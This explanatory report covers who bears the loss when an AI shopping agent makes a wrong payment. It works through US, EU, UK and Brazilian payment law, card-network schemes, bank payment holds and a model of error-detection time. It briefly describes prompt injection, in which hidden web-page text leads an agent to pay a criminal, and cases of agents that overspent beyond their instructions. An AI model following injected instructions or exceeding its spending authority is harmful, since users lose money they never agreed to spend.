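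Goodwin considers this question largely settled, but the wording leaves some doubt. The exception applies to a "person", and CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits that term to human beings and organisations, which excludes an AI agent. The bank can still argue that the consumer gave her credentials to the company running the agent or, if she runs it on her own laptop, that she made the payment herself using software. She would probably lose either way, and if she kept the 100 printer cartridges, the bank could add that she benefited from the payment.

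The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group for US retail banks, is less confident than Goodwin. After a symposium on the subject, it reported that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the 1978 statute behind Regulation E, has an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

A consumer can end the exception by notifying her bank, but deleting the agent's app may not be enough. If the agent overspends on Monday and she tells the bank that evening that the agent may no longer make transfers, she probably remains liable for Monday's purchase but not for one it makes on Tuesday.

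Wells Fargo's online terms, effective from 24 November 2026, treat every transaction by a customer's AI agent as authorised, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms for January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab also refuse to let outside agents move money from customers' accounts. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids contracts that waive consumers' rights under it, so these terms cannot make a consumer pay for a transfer that Regulation E treats as unauthorised.

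### Credit cards

Regulation Z recognises more kinds of authority. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, credit card use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, as determined by state law. Actual authority comes from the cardholder's instructions. Implied authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives the seller good reason to believe the user may make the purchase.

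In the cartridge order, the agent had actual authority to buy only 10. But the manager had given it a working card, and 100 cartridges is a plausible order for an office, so the supplier could argue that the agent had apparent authority to buy all 100. That argument would be weaker if the agent had ordered 10,000 for an office with three employees.

The CFPB's commentary also covers cards given to family members or coworkers. If one of them exceeds the authority the cardholder gave, the cardholder is liable unless she has notified the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. A court would have to decide whether to extend the rule to software, but the reason for it applies to an agent too, since the cardholder chose to trust it.

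A cardholder owes nothing, not even the usual $50, if someone without authority orders goods online using only her card details. Before holding her liable, the issuer must investigate, for example by comparing the order with her earlier purchases or checking where the goods went. If her own agent made a mistake, this evidence would often count against her, because the goods came to her address.

Unlike Regulation Z's billing-error procedure, these liability limits also protect businesses. The office can rely on them, although a business that gets at least 10 employee cards from one issuer may agree to different terms with that issuer.

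### Wires and instant payments by businesses

Article 4A gives more importance to how the bank checked the payment order. If a business and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a digital key, and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the business, even if nobody there authorised it. An agent with the office's key passes this check whether it buys 10 cartridges or 100.

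The business can avoid liability by proving that the order came from an outsider who did not get access through the business. That might help after a break-in at the bank, but not when the business's own agent made the error.

A written limit could help more. Suppose the office has told its bank in writing to refuse any payment order from the agent above $500, and the bank sends $4,000 anyway. The office can argue that the order does not bind it, because under Article 4A the bank is supposed to follow such instructions as well as the security procedure.

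Consumers who send instant payments rely mainly on Regulation E instead.

### European and British rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) also separates authorised payments from unauthorised ones. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to show that she did. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer has up to 13 months to report it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are very similar.

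Europe's strong customer authentication rules make it harder for an agent to spend without its user noticing, because the user must approve a specific amount and payee for most online payments. A user who expects to pay €400 may notice that the approval request on her phone is for €4,000. If she approves it without reading it, she has probably authorised the payment.

PSD2 also allows refunds for some authorised payments. When a payment is made through the seller, as card payments are, the payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected. Someone who gave an agent general permission to buy cartridges might use this rule. Her bank could reply that the agent specified exactly €4,000 on her behalf, and the outcome would depend on whether the agent's approval counts as hers. Banks can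 exclude this right in contracts with businesses.

EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace much of PSD2. The agreement extends refunds to customers tricked by a criminal posing as their bank. British banks must already reimburse many victims of payment scams. Both refund rules deal with deception, so they would not cover a customer whose agent ordered too much from an honest supplier.

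### Bad choices, exceeded instructions and manipulation

Suppose the manager had told her agent only to keep the office stocked, and it bought 100 cartridges. The agent followed its instructions but chose badly, so the payment is authorised under all of these rules. Goodwin gives the example of an agent booking a connecting flight that meets all of the user's criteria but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The user could argue that she had implicitly asked for a ticket she could use. The agent's provider could answer that she never mentioned connection times.

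In the original example, the manager asked for 10 cartridges and the agent exceeded its instructions. She still has a weak claim against her bank, but she has a better one against the company that provides the agent if that company promised in its contract that the agent would follow her instructions. Payment statutes do not settle this dispute. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases individually, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A provider's terms may also limit how much it has to pay.

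A criminal might also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, warned that such an attack could empty a customer's account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

When a criminal exploits an AI agent, the consumer's reversal rights may depend heavily on the type of payment. The CFPB's commentary on credit cards treats a transaction as unauthorised if a person obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". A cardholder could argue that a criminal who tricked her agent into buying something initiated the purchase through fraud. The equivalent comment on Regulation E covers a person who obtained the means of access by fraud, which includes a thief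 who steals a debit card number from the agent. If he instead persuades the agent to send him money, he never obtains the card number, and the bank can argue that the consumer's own agent made the transfer.

A criminal can also use his own agent and pretend that it belongs to the customer. If the customer never gave that agent access, the payment is unauthorised. According to a commentary for company lawyers on Mondaq, an honest misreading, a hijacked agent and an impersonator may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. A bank may therefore have to decide on provisional credit before it knows which of the three occurred.

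### Remedies that do not depend on authorisation

A buyer who uses an agent keeps her ordinary rights against the seller. If the agent orders ten cartridges and seven arrive, a consumer can still dispute the credit card charge. Regulation Z also covers goods that the consumer did not accept. Goodwin expects some buyers to abuse these rights by claiming a failed delivery when they merely dislike the purchase.

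The cartridge order does not fit these grounds well, because the supplier delivered the number he had agreed with the agent. A consumer who refused the boxes at the door could say that she had not accepted them, but the supplier could answer that the agent had already made a binding contract for 100.

Regulation Z separately lets a cardholder raise some of her claims against a merchant with her card issuer if the merchant will not resolve the dispute. She can claim no more than she still owes on the purchase when she first complains, so she loses this right if she pays the bill before complaining. The rule gives her no new claim against the merchant, so if state law holds her to the agent's contract, she has nothing to raise with the issuer.

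The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, recognises contracts made by software. The *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a guide for developers from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the Act also addresses errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated ordering system might rely on this provision. It does not fit the manager's case, because her own software made the mistake.

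A returns policy such as Target's is often more useful because it applies no matter who made the mistake. But policies differ between shops, and an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a final-sale item, which the customer cannot return. Goodwin suggests that agents warn users about such terms before buying.

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can cancel within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can wait until it gets the goods back or the buyer proves they were sent. The buyer usually pays the return postage. Since June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online cancellation function. The UK has the same 14-day right.

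This right suits agents' mistakes unusually well because the period starts when the goods arrive. A woman who ignored every notification and received 10 times as many boxes as she expected would still have two weeks from delivery to use it. The right excludes some purchases, including goods made to order, food that spoils quickly and hotel rooms for particular dates. It also excludes flights, so it would not help the passenger with the one-hour connection. It does not protect businesses, so the office could not use it either.

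### What the card networks require and promise

According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users shop through agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, keep the agent within the user's limits, and preserve records of each transaction. These duties may prevent some mistakes and make others easier to prove, but they do not give cardholders a right to a refund when the agent misunderstands them. Goodwin adds that a company that follows the rules can probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it.

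Mastercard has released open-source software called Verifiable Intent, which creates a record of what a user authorised. It builds on Agent Pay, Mastercard's system for agents, and on a protocol from Google.

Card networks already promise not to hold cardholders liable for unauthorised purchases, subject to conditions. A merchant that cannot prove the cardholder authorised a purchase may then bear the loss. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, merchants that have no accepted way to prove this for purchases made by agents are likely to block agents with their existing fraud controls.

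American Express offers broader protection. Its Agent Purchase Protection, launched in April 2026, covers purchases by agents registered with the company. According to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, an article on a Vietnamese technology website, critics note that it covers errors, such as software bugs or information the AI made up, but not fraud. A cardholder whose registered agent bought 100 cartridges seems to have a good claim. A cardholder whose agent was unregistered, or was manipulated through a prompt injection, would have to rely on ordinary card rights.

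OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, announced on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, asks users to approve each purchase. ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026) explains that existing dispute protections still apply. The approval step gives the user a chance to notice that the order is for 100 cartridges. If she misses the error, she will find it much harder to dispute the purchase later as unauthorised. OpenAI has suggested that future versions could let agents buy within preset limits, which would remove that check.

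Cardholders can also give their card details directly to an agent, without using a card network's system. Cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work with agents when customers allow it, while JPMorgan has been blocking such purchases, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Executives at other large banks doubt they could reliably detect and stop agents.

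### Signed mandates as evidence

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records a user's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed statement that others can check for tampering. An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent may make while the user is away. A cart mandate records the exact items and price of a purchase.

If the manager signs an intent mandate for 10 cartridges at up to $500 and the agent orders 100, the mandate and the order together show that the agent exceeded her instructions. That would strengthen her claim against the agent's provider. It might also help her against the supplier, if his software received the mandate before he accepted the order. He could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to order 100 when he had her signed limit of 10. If he had not received the limit by then, the mandate would not weaken that argument.

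Mandates can also hurt the user. A mandate for "printer cartridges, up to $5,000" would help the supplier prove that the manager had authorised the whole order. She would face a similar problem if the agent misheard her and drafted a mandate for 100 cartridges, and she signed it without reading it.

The parties would need the agent's logs to establish what the user originally told it, because a signature does not show this. The agent's provider usually holds those logs. A commentary for company lawyers advises businesses to secure access to them in their contracts and to make sure they can link each record to a specific purchase.

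Better evidence may still settle many disputes. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that who bears the loss will often depend on which party can prove its version of events. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation similarly argues that existing law can allocate liability, but that the parties need practical ways to demonstrate delegated authority (GLEIF, 2026). The foundation has an interest in this conclusion because it runs an identification system for companies. Proof of an error helps the user only if a law or contract makes another party pay for it.

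### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

Waller named liability as one of the main obstacles to letting agents shop on their own and asked who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) wrote in July that the industry had barely begun to answer that question.

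Several people have proposed making the agent's provider pay. At the Clearing House conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer at Amazon Pay, would divide responsibility according to the mandate (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). A customer who set no proper limits could bear the loss, but if the agent broke a clear mandate, the regulated company responsible for it could pay.

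Kamdar's division gives each side a reason to prevent the errors it can control. The provider can test whether its software confuses 10 with 100, and the user can state a budget. But the division works badly when the instruction is ambiguous, as many ordinary requests are. It also leaves the user with the loss when the agent is given a clear instruction and still makes a poor choice, such as the flight with the short connection.

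Existing dispute procedures don't suit either proposal well, because the agent's provider doesn't have to take part in a chargeback. Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September that dispute processes do not involve all the relevant parties, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). If the cardholder wins a chargeback over the 100 cartridges, the honest supplier loses $4,000 and has to pursue the provider himself. Large merchants may be able to shift that risk by contract, but Goodwin doubts that smaller ones have the bargaining power.

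### The cartridge order under each payment method

The table shows how US rules apply to the $4,000 order if the buyer asked for 10 cartridges, the agent ordered 100 and the supplier shipped them all without seeing any limit. It leaves out special cover such as American Express's.

| Payment method | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Probably liable, because the agent had a valid card and apparent authority. A claim about quantity is weak, since the supplier sent what the agent ordered. | Probably liable for the same reason. Regulation Z's billing-error procedure does not apply, so other disputes depend on network rules and contracts. |
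| ACH debit | The bank can return the debit for about 60 days if she signs a statement that she did not authorise it or that it broke the agreed terms. She may not be able to sign truthfully if the agent's consent counts as hers. | The bank can return the debit only until the second banking day after settlement. Later returns need the agreement of the supplier's bank. |
| Instant payment | Regulation E probably treats the payment as authorised. Her bank can send a recall request, which the supplier's bank may refuse. | The payment probably binds the business if its bank followed the agreed security procedure. The bank can send a recall request. |
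| Stablecoin | No bank can reverse the payment, and the issuer is unlikely to freeze an honest supplier's tokens. She needs the supplier's agreement or a court order. | The same. |

An ACH debit gives the consumer the best chance of recovering the money quickly, but the supplier can still sue her for the price if the contract the agent made binds her. An EU consumer who cancelled within 14 days would end the contract, so the supplier would have no claim for the price once she sent back the cartridges.

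## What has happened where banks delay payments on purpose?

Banks that delay payments on purpose have mostly done so to stop fraud. In the United Kingdom, losses from one common type of scam fell by about a fifth after October 2024, when banks gained more time to hold suspicious payments. But other safeguards took effect at about the same time, and nobody has measured how much the holds contributed. In Brazil, where the main scheme starts after the money has left the payer's account, banks recovered less than a tenth of the money customers contested in 2025. Neither scheme covers an honest mistake by the payer, so the results apply only indirectly to AI agents' errors.

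### The British hold

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, and most Faster Payments arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold a payment longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British banks treat customers, explains the time limits in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank must have its grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order, and can hold the payment until the end of the fourth.

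If a customer orders a payment on Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to find grounds for suspicion and until the following Wednesday to decide. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it is satisfied that it should make the payment, it must do so immediately, even if it has days left.

During the hold, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but she cannot spend it. The bank must normally tell her about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the business day after it received the order. It must also cover any interest and charges the delay causes. If the hold makes her late with a credit card bill, the bank refunds the late fee, but it does not compensate her for an investment she missed.

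The rule covers sterling payments within the UK that payers start themselves. It excludes payments abroad and those made through the payee, such as card payments. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that it won't apply to them.

The FCA warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because even customers with regular habits sometimes do something different. It removed a list of warning signs of fraud from its draft guidance after many firms objected that the list would go out of date and would push banks to delay a payment whenever one of the signs appeared. Others wanted to keep the list because they feared that banks would otherwise hold too many legitimate payments.

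Some firms also raised a problem with apps that start payments from a customer's bank account. Such an app cannot cancel a payment once the bank has held it, and may wait four days to learn the outcome. A shop might assume the sale has failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. The FCA replied that it had no power to change the rules on cancellation. An AI agent that pays this way could treat the held payment as a failure and buy the same goods elsewhere.

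### Reimbursement leaves the payment final

In the same month, British banks also had to start reimbursing customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The victim's bank and the receiving bank normally split the cost equally.

If a criminal persuades a woman to send £1,000 for a car that doesn't exist, her bank refunds her the £1,000 and collects £500 from the criminal's bank. The original payment remains final, and the criminal may still have the money. In a card chargeback, by contrast, the merchant's bank usually takes the money from the merchant.

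Victims got back 88% of the money they lost, or £316 million, in the first 18 months of the reimbursement requirement, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's data page (PSR, 2026). The figure excludes scams that the requirement does not cover, such as those involving payments abroad, as the PSR notes elsewhere. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

Much less of the money came back from the accounts that received it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that receiving banks had returned 16% of the value of claims, and at least some money in 28% of cases. The PSR's figures cover a different period and set of firms, but the gap is wide enough to show that banks funded most of the reimbursement themselves.

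Recovery also depended on the victim's bank. Large banks that had belonged to an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme got back 19% of the value of their customers' claims, while small firms got back 5% or 6%. Frontier suggests that large banks may recognise fraud sooner and have better procedures for contacting the other bank.

The requirement does not cover disputes over the quality, delivery or terms of a purchase, so even an office small enough to qualify could not claim for its agent's cartridge order.

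### Did the holds reduce losses?

*Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, by Frontier Economics, compares scams between April and December 2023 with those in the year from October 2024. Annual losses over Faster Payments fell by £73 million, or about 21%. To compare the periods fairly, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so the figures leave out many investment scams, whose victims may not realise for months or years that they have lost their money.

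The PSR had asked Frontier to evaluate reimbursement and the publication of data on banks' performance, but not the longer hold. Banks also made many other changes in these years. In a sample of 23 firms, 20 reported doing more to monitor payments, about 15 had changed their warnings, about 12 spoke to customers more often about risky payments, and eight had introduced or changed holds. A service that checks whether the recipient's name matches the account also came to cover almost all Faster Payments.

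One firm's experience shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It had expected reimbursement to cost as much as £20 million a year, so it began holding payments flagged by its fraud software until it had investigated them. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. But the firm also added new detection models, clearer warnings and closer checks on incoming payments as part of the same programme, and its forecast may have been too high.

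Other measures can probably prevent many scams without a long delay. One bank added an indicator to its app that shows whether a call is really from the bank, and introduced new rules for detecting criminals who impersonate it. It reported that these impersonation scams fell by more than 70%.

The evaluation gives better evidence for reimbursement than for holds. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the rate changed by no more than 23%. Frontier sees this as a sign that reimbursement worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. Part of the pattern may be chance, since a firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway.

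Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which neither the hold nor the reimbursement requirement covers. Annual losses from scams involving these payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics still concludes that the policies it evaluated brought more benefits than costs in the short term.

The hold gives a bank time to investigate and the reimbursement requirement gives it a financial reason to do so, so the two probably reinforce each other. To isolate the effect of the hold, researchers would need to compare similar payments that banks did and did not delay. The FCA expects banks to record why they held each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually made it, which would help. But RPC (2024), an opinion from the committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the plan for monitoring the policy "Weak" and called for more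 detail on the data. The FCA said it would first collect data through its ordinary supervision and consult on permanent arrangements later.

### The cost to genuine payments

A bank that screens for rare events will stop many genuine payments. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are scams. Its software catches 60 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 genuine payments. The bank then holds about 1,060 payments, and roughly 1,000 of them are genuine, or about 17 for each scam it catches.

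The real ratio in Britain is unknown because banks did not give Frontier comparable figures on how many payments they held, how often their suspicions were wrong, or how many genuine payments they delayed. One firm said it held more payments at first, but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments. The ombudsman who handles customers' complaints reported relatively few about delays.

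Delays may hurt businesses more than consumers, because business payments tend to be larger and a delay can hold up wages, supplies or a property purchase. A hold on all payments is therefore less attractive for an office that relies on an agent to buy things it needs quickly.

Banks also need staff to manage holds, because scam victims often trust the criminal and ignore warnings. Staff may have to call a victim several times, sometimes for hours, before the victim accepts that something is wrong. One large bank spent £3.6 million expanding its fraud prevention team. It now detects 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment goes through, which it attributes to better software as well as the extra staff.

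Banks find it particularly difficult to stop scams involving small payments. One firm described its ability to prevent scams involving single, low-value payments as "almost non-existent", because investigating every alert would overwhelm its staff and annoy customers. An agent's mistaken $40 purchase would be just as hard to detect.

### Chasing money through Pix

Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, has had a special return mechanism for fraud and operational failures, such as a technical fault at a bank, since 2021. Banco Central do Brasil's presentation *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) describes how the original version handled fraud. The victim's bank notified the recipient's bank, which blocked the funds in the recipient's account and then investigated. If it accepted the complaint, the victim's bank had up to 72 hours to request a return, and the recipient's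 bank sent back whatever was available.

On average, the mechanism recovered 9.3% of the contested value in 2025. The central bank says recovery was limited because criminals quickly spread the money across other accounts, while banks could block only the first one.

Suppose a criminal receives R$1,000 at noon and sends it to two accomplices five minutes later. The victim complains at one o'clock, and the bank immediately blocks the first account but finds it empty. A longer investigation would not help, so the time between the payment and the block matters far more than the time the bank then takes to decide.

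A wider version of the mechanism came into force on 2 February 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Pix* (2026). When a victim's bank opens a claim, a central system traces payments onward from the first account and identifies those that probably carried the stolen money. It then sends a blocking request to the banks that received them. Each bank has up to seven days to accept or reject the claim against its customer. Money can be returned from an account only if every claim in the chain back to the victim's payment has been accepted.

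The central bank illustrates the process with a victim who lost R$1,000. The system sends one request at a time until it has recovered the full sum.

| Request | Money blocked | Money returned | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to the fraudster's account | R$0 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Second | R$200 | R$200 | R$200 |
| Third | R$0 | R$0 | R$200 |
| Fourth | R$50 | R$50 | R$250 |
| Fifth | R$800 | R$750 | R$1,000 |

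The original mechanism would have stopped after the first request and recovered nothing. Real cases will often turn out worse than this example because the system follows only a limited number of transfers and loses the trail if someone withdraws the money in cash or buys cryptocurrency with it. Tracing also affects more people who may be innocent. If an accomplice spends R$400 of the stolen money at a shop, the system might send the shop's bank a request to block that sum during the investigation.

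The effect of the new version is still uncertain. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) listed it as work in progress on 26 March 2026. If recovery rises, tracing may not be the only cause. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) describes a button that banks added to their apps in October 2025 so that customers could contest a payment directly. Faster complaints could raise recovery even without tracing. Since November 2024, Pix has also limited payments from an unregistered device to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day, which should reduce losses from stolen passwords.

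The British and Brazilian recovery rates, 16% and 9.3%, measure slightly different things, but both are low. Banks save the whole sum if they stop a fraudulent payment before it leaves, but usually recover only a small part afterwards.

### Delays based on size or pattern

Regulators and banks can also delay payments without evidence of a crime. India's central bank has proposed delaying larger digital payments, and banks in Singapore hold some transfers that are unusual for the customer's account.

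A rule based on payment size would work better than the British one against some agent errors. If a bank held every payment above $1,000, it would delay the $4,000 cartridge order without suspecting anyone. It would also delay the office's rent and many other correct payments, and miss an agent that made 100 mistaken payments of $40.

A rule that delayed only unusual payments would hold up fewer routine ones, but it might miss the cartridge order. The payment would look normal if the office often spends $4,000 with this supplier on other goods.

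### From fraud to honest mistakes

The British hold could help if a criminal manipulated an agent through prompt injection, because the bank could then suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank would have no such grounds if the agent simply confused 10 with 100.

If a bank held the cartridge payment and called the manager, the conversation would probably be much easier than one with a scam victim, because she has no attachment to the agent's choice and would recognise the mistake as soon as she heard the amount. But the British rule gives her no new right to cancel. Once the bank learns that the supplier is honest, it has no legal reason to keep delaying the payment, and she can stop it only with the bank's agreement or under some other right.

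Pix Automático, a Pix feature for recurring bills, more closely resembles payments by agents. A customer gives permission once, and a company can then collect sums that vary from month to month. The customer receives a notice when each payment is scheduled, whether or not anyone suspects fraud, so she can check the amount before the money leaves her account. An agent's provider could send a similar notice before each purchase.

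Recovery rates for fraud probably understate the chance of getting money back from an honest recipient, who has no reason to hide it. Citibank got back 43% of its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders by asking, although one case involving professional investors is weak evidence about suppliers. A supplier's answer would probably depend on whether they had already shipped the goods.

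## Would a delay let an AI agent's error be caught in time?

A delay helps only if someone notices the AI agent's error before the delay ends, so the answer depends mostly on the kind of error. Software that compares each payment with the user's instructions could spot a wrong amount within seconds, and an hour's delay would be more than enough time to stop the payment. If the agent buys the wrong goods, the user may not find out until the box arrives days later. Some errors also become hard to undo well before the deadline for reversing the payment, because the seller ships the goods or the recipient spends the money.

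### A simple model of detection time

The following model is an illustration that uses assumed detection times, so it can't predict how real users would fare. Suppose a manager is equally likely to discover an error in any given minute, however long she has already missed it. Her detection time then follows an exponential distribution. If it averages T, and she can stop or reverse a payment for a period W, the share of errors she notices in time is:

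share = 1 − e^(−W/T)

| Average detection time | 10 seconds to act | 1 hour to act | 2 days to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 0.01% | 4% | 86% |
| 1 week | 0.002% | 0.6% | 25% |

The share of errors the manager notices in time depends only on the ratio of the window, W, to her average detection time, T. To notice 95% of errors in time, she needs a window about three times as long as T, and for 99%, 4.6 times as long. Faster detection can therefore replace a longer delay. A manager who takes 10 minutes on average and has a one-hour window notices the same share of errors in time as one who takes a day and has a six-day window. The supplier would much prefer the one-hour window, because he can rely on his money sooner.

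The model overestimates the chance of catching errors that nobody can see at first. Suppose the cartridges take four days to arrive, and the manager doesn't look at the order before then. A two-day window would close before she could notice the error. If she takes a day on average to notice it after delivery, a five-day window gives her a 63% chance of acting in time. The 14-day right to cancel in EU consumer law avoids this problem because the period starts when the goods arrive.

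A single average can also mislead when errors come to light in different ways. Suppose an alert reveals half of an agent's errors after 10 minutes on average, and the user discovers the other half after five days on average. A one-hour window would catch about half of all errors, nearly all from the group with alerts. An estimate based only on the overall average of about two and a half days would put that share below 2%. Extending the window to two days would raise the actual share only to about two-thirds.

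The manager also needs time to respond. If she discovers the error 50 minutes into a one-hour window and spends 20 minutes trying to reach her bank, she is too late.

### When the agent repeats its error

An agent can make the same mistake many times before anyone notices. Suppose it makes 60 mistaken $50 payments an hour, its manager notices after six hours, and she can reverse a payment only within two hours after it is made. By then the agent has spent $18,000. She can recover the $6,000 from the last two hours, but not the first $12,000.

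If the agent spends v per hour, detection takes D hours and the reversal window lasts W hours, the final loss is v × (D − W) whenever D is longer than W. Each hour of faster detection saves $3,000 here, as does each extra hour of reversal time until the window covers all six hours. If D varies exponentially around an average of T, the final loss averages v × T × e^(−W/T). The share of the money that becomes final is e^(−W/T), which is also the share of single errors that the manager misses. For a six-hour average and a two-hour window, this share is 72%.

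With a spending cap of $500 a day, the agent would have to stop after 10 payments, which would take 10 minutes. All 10 would be final by the time the manager noticed, but she would have lost $500 instead of $12,000.

A small real case resembles the repeated error. In May 2026, an agent meant to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The operator had set no spending limit and required no human approval. The bill grew by about $272 an hour on average, so he would have saved roughly three-quarters of it by noticing after six hours.

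AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, even though it had already supplied the computing and the operator could not return it. A seller with smaller margins might have insisted on full payment.

### Two wrong amounts

An AI agent and a bank's employees each made a payment that was far too large. The bank could reverse its payment, but the agent's owner could not.

In February 2026, a stranger on X asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent had its own cryptocurrency wallet and often gave money to people who begged for it. It decided to send the man a few hundred dollars' worth of a token named after it, but sent its entire holding of about 52.4 million tokens.

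Reported values of the tokens differ, largely because the price kept moving. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put them at roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer. ForkLog valued them at $440,000 soon afterwards, and SolanaFloor later put them at almost $550,000. The recipient sold them all for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers and his own sale pushed the price down. That sum is probably the best guide to what the agent's owner could have raised by selling them quickly.

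In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's developer, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, put the loss at roughly $450,000 and blamed the agent's lost memory. A software fault had crashed its previous session, and after Pash started a new one, the agent had no memory of a stranger's earlier gift of 5% of all the tokens in existence. It bought about $300 worth for the man, checked its balance only afterward, and treated all 52 million tokens as the ones it had just bought.

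An X user suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread raw data and sent 1,000 times as many. Pash's version fits the facts better, because the agent emptied its wallet, and a thousandfold misreading would have matched the full balance only by coincidence.

Pash learned of the transfer from strangers who flooded his phone with messages. An office's purchasing agent would not have such an audience. That morning, with nobody to alert him, Pash had discovered the crash more than six hours after it happened. The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. Even if Solana had let Pash reverse the transfer for a whole day, he would have had to do so within those 15 minutes to avoid taking the tokens from people who had paid for them.

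Citigroup made a much larger error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The bank's screening for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments to an account in Brazil. Staff cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck in the system, so an employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*).

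A second employee checked the entry and missed the error too. The bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day. The overnight wait after approval did not help, because nobody looked at the payment again. About 90 minutes after the payment appeared in the accounts, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later.

No money had left the bank. Citigroup said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that nobody could have carried out a payment of that size, according to Lake (2025) in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. The bank controlled the records on both sides, so it could undo the transfer without anyone's permission. It had no such control over the money it wired to Revlon's lenders in 2020.

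The size of the error probably also made it easier to catch. An extra $81 trillion stands out in a bank's totals, but an extra $3,600 for printer cartridges would not. Smaller errors are also more common. Citigroup had 10 "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024, in which it paid the wrong amount but was able to recover the money, and 13 the year before. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody knows how often other banks have them or how quickly they notice.

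### How different errors come to light

The kind of error determines which record or event can reveal it. The examples below all involve an office that buys printer cartridges.

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The agent pays $4,000 on an invoice for $400 | A comparison of the payment with the invoice, within seconds |
| Duplicate | The agent pays the same invoice twice | A search for earlier payments with the same invoice number, within seconds |
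| Wrong payee | The agent pays a company with a similar name | A check of the account name, or the real supplier's reminder weeks later |
| Wrong goods | The agent orders cartridges that do not fit the printer | Someone opening the box |
| Manipulated instruction | Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a thief | An unfamiliar name on the statement, or goods that never arrive |
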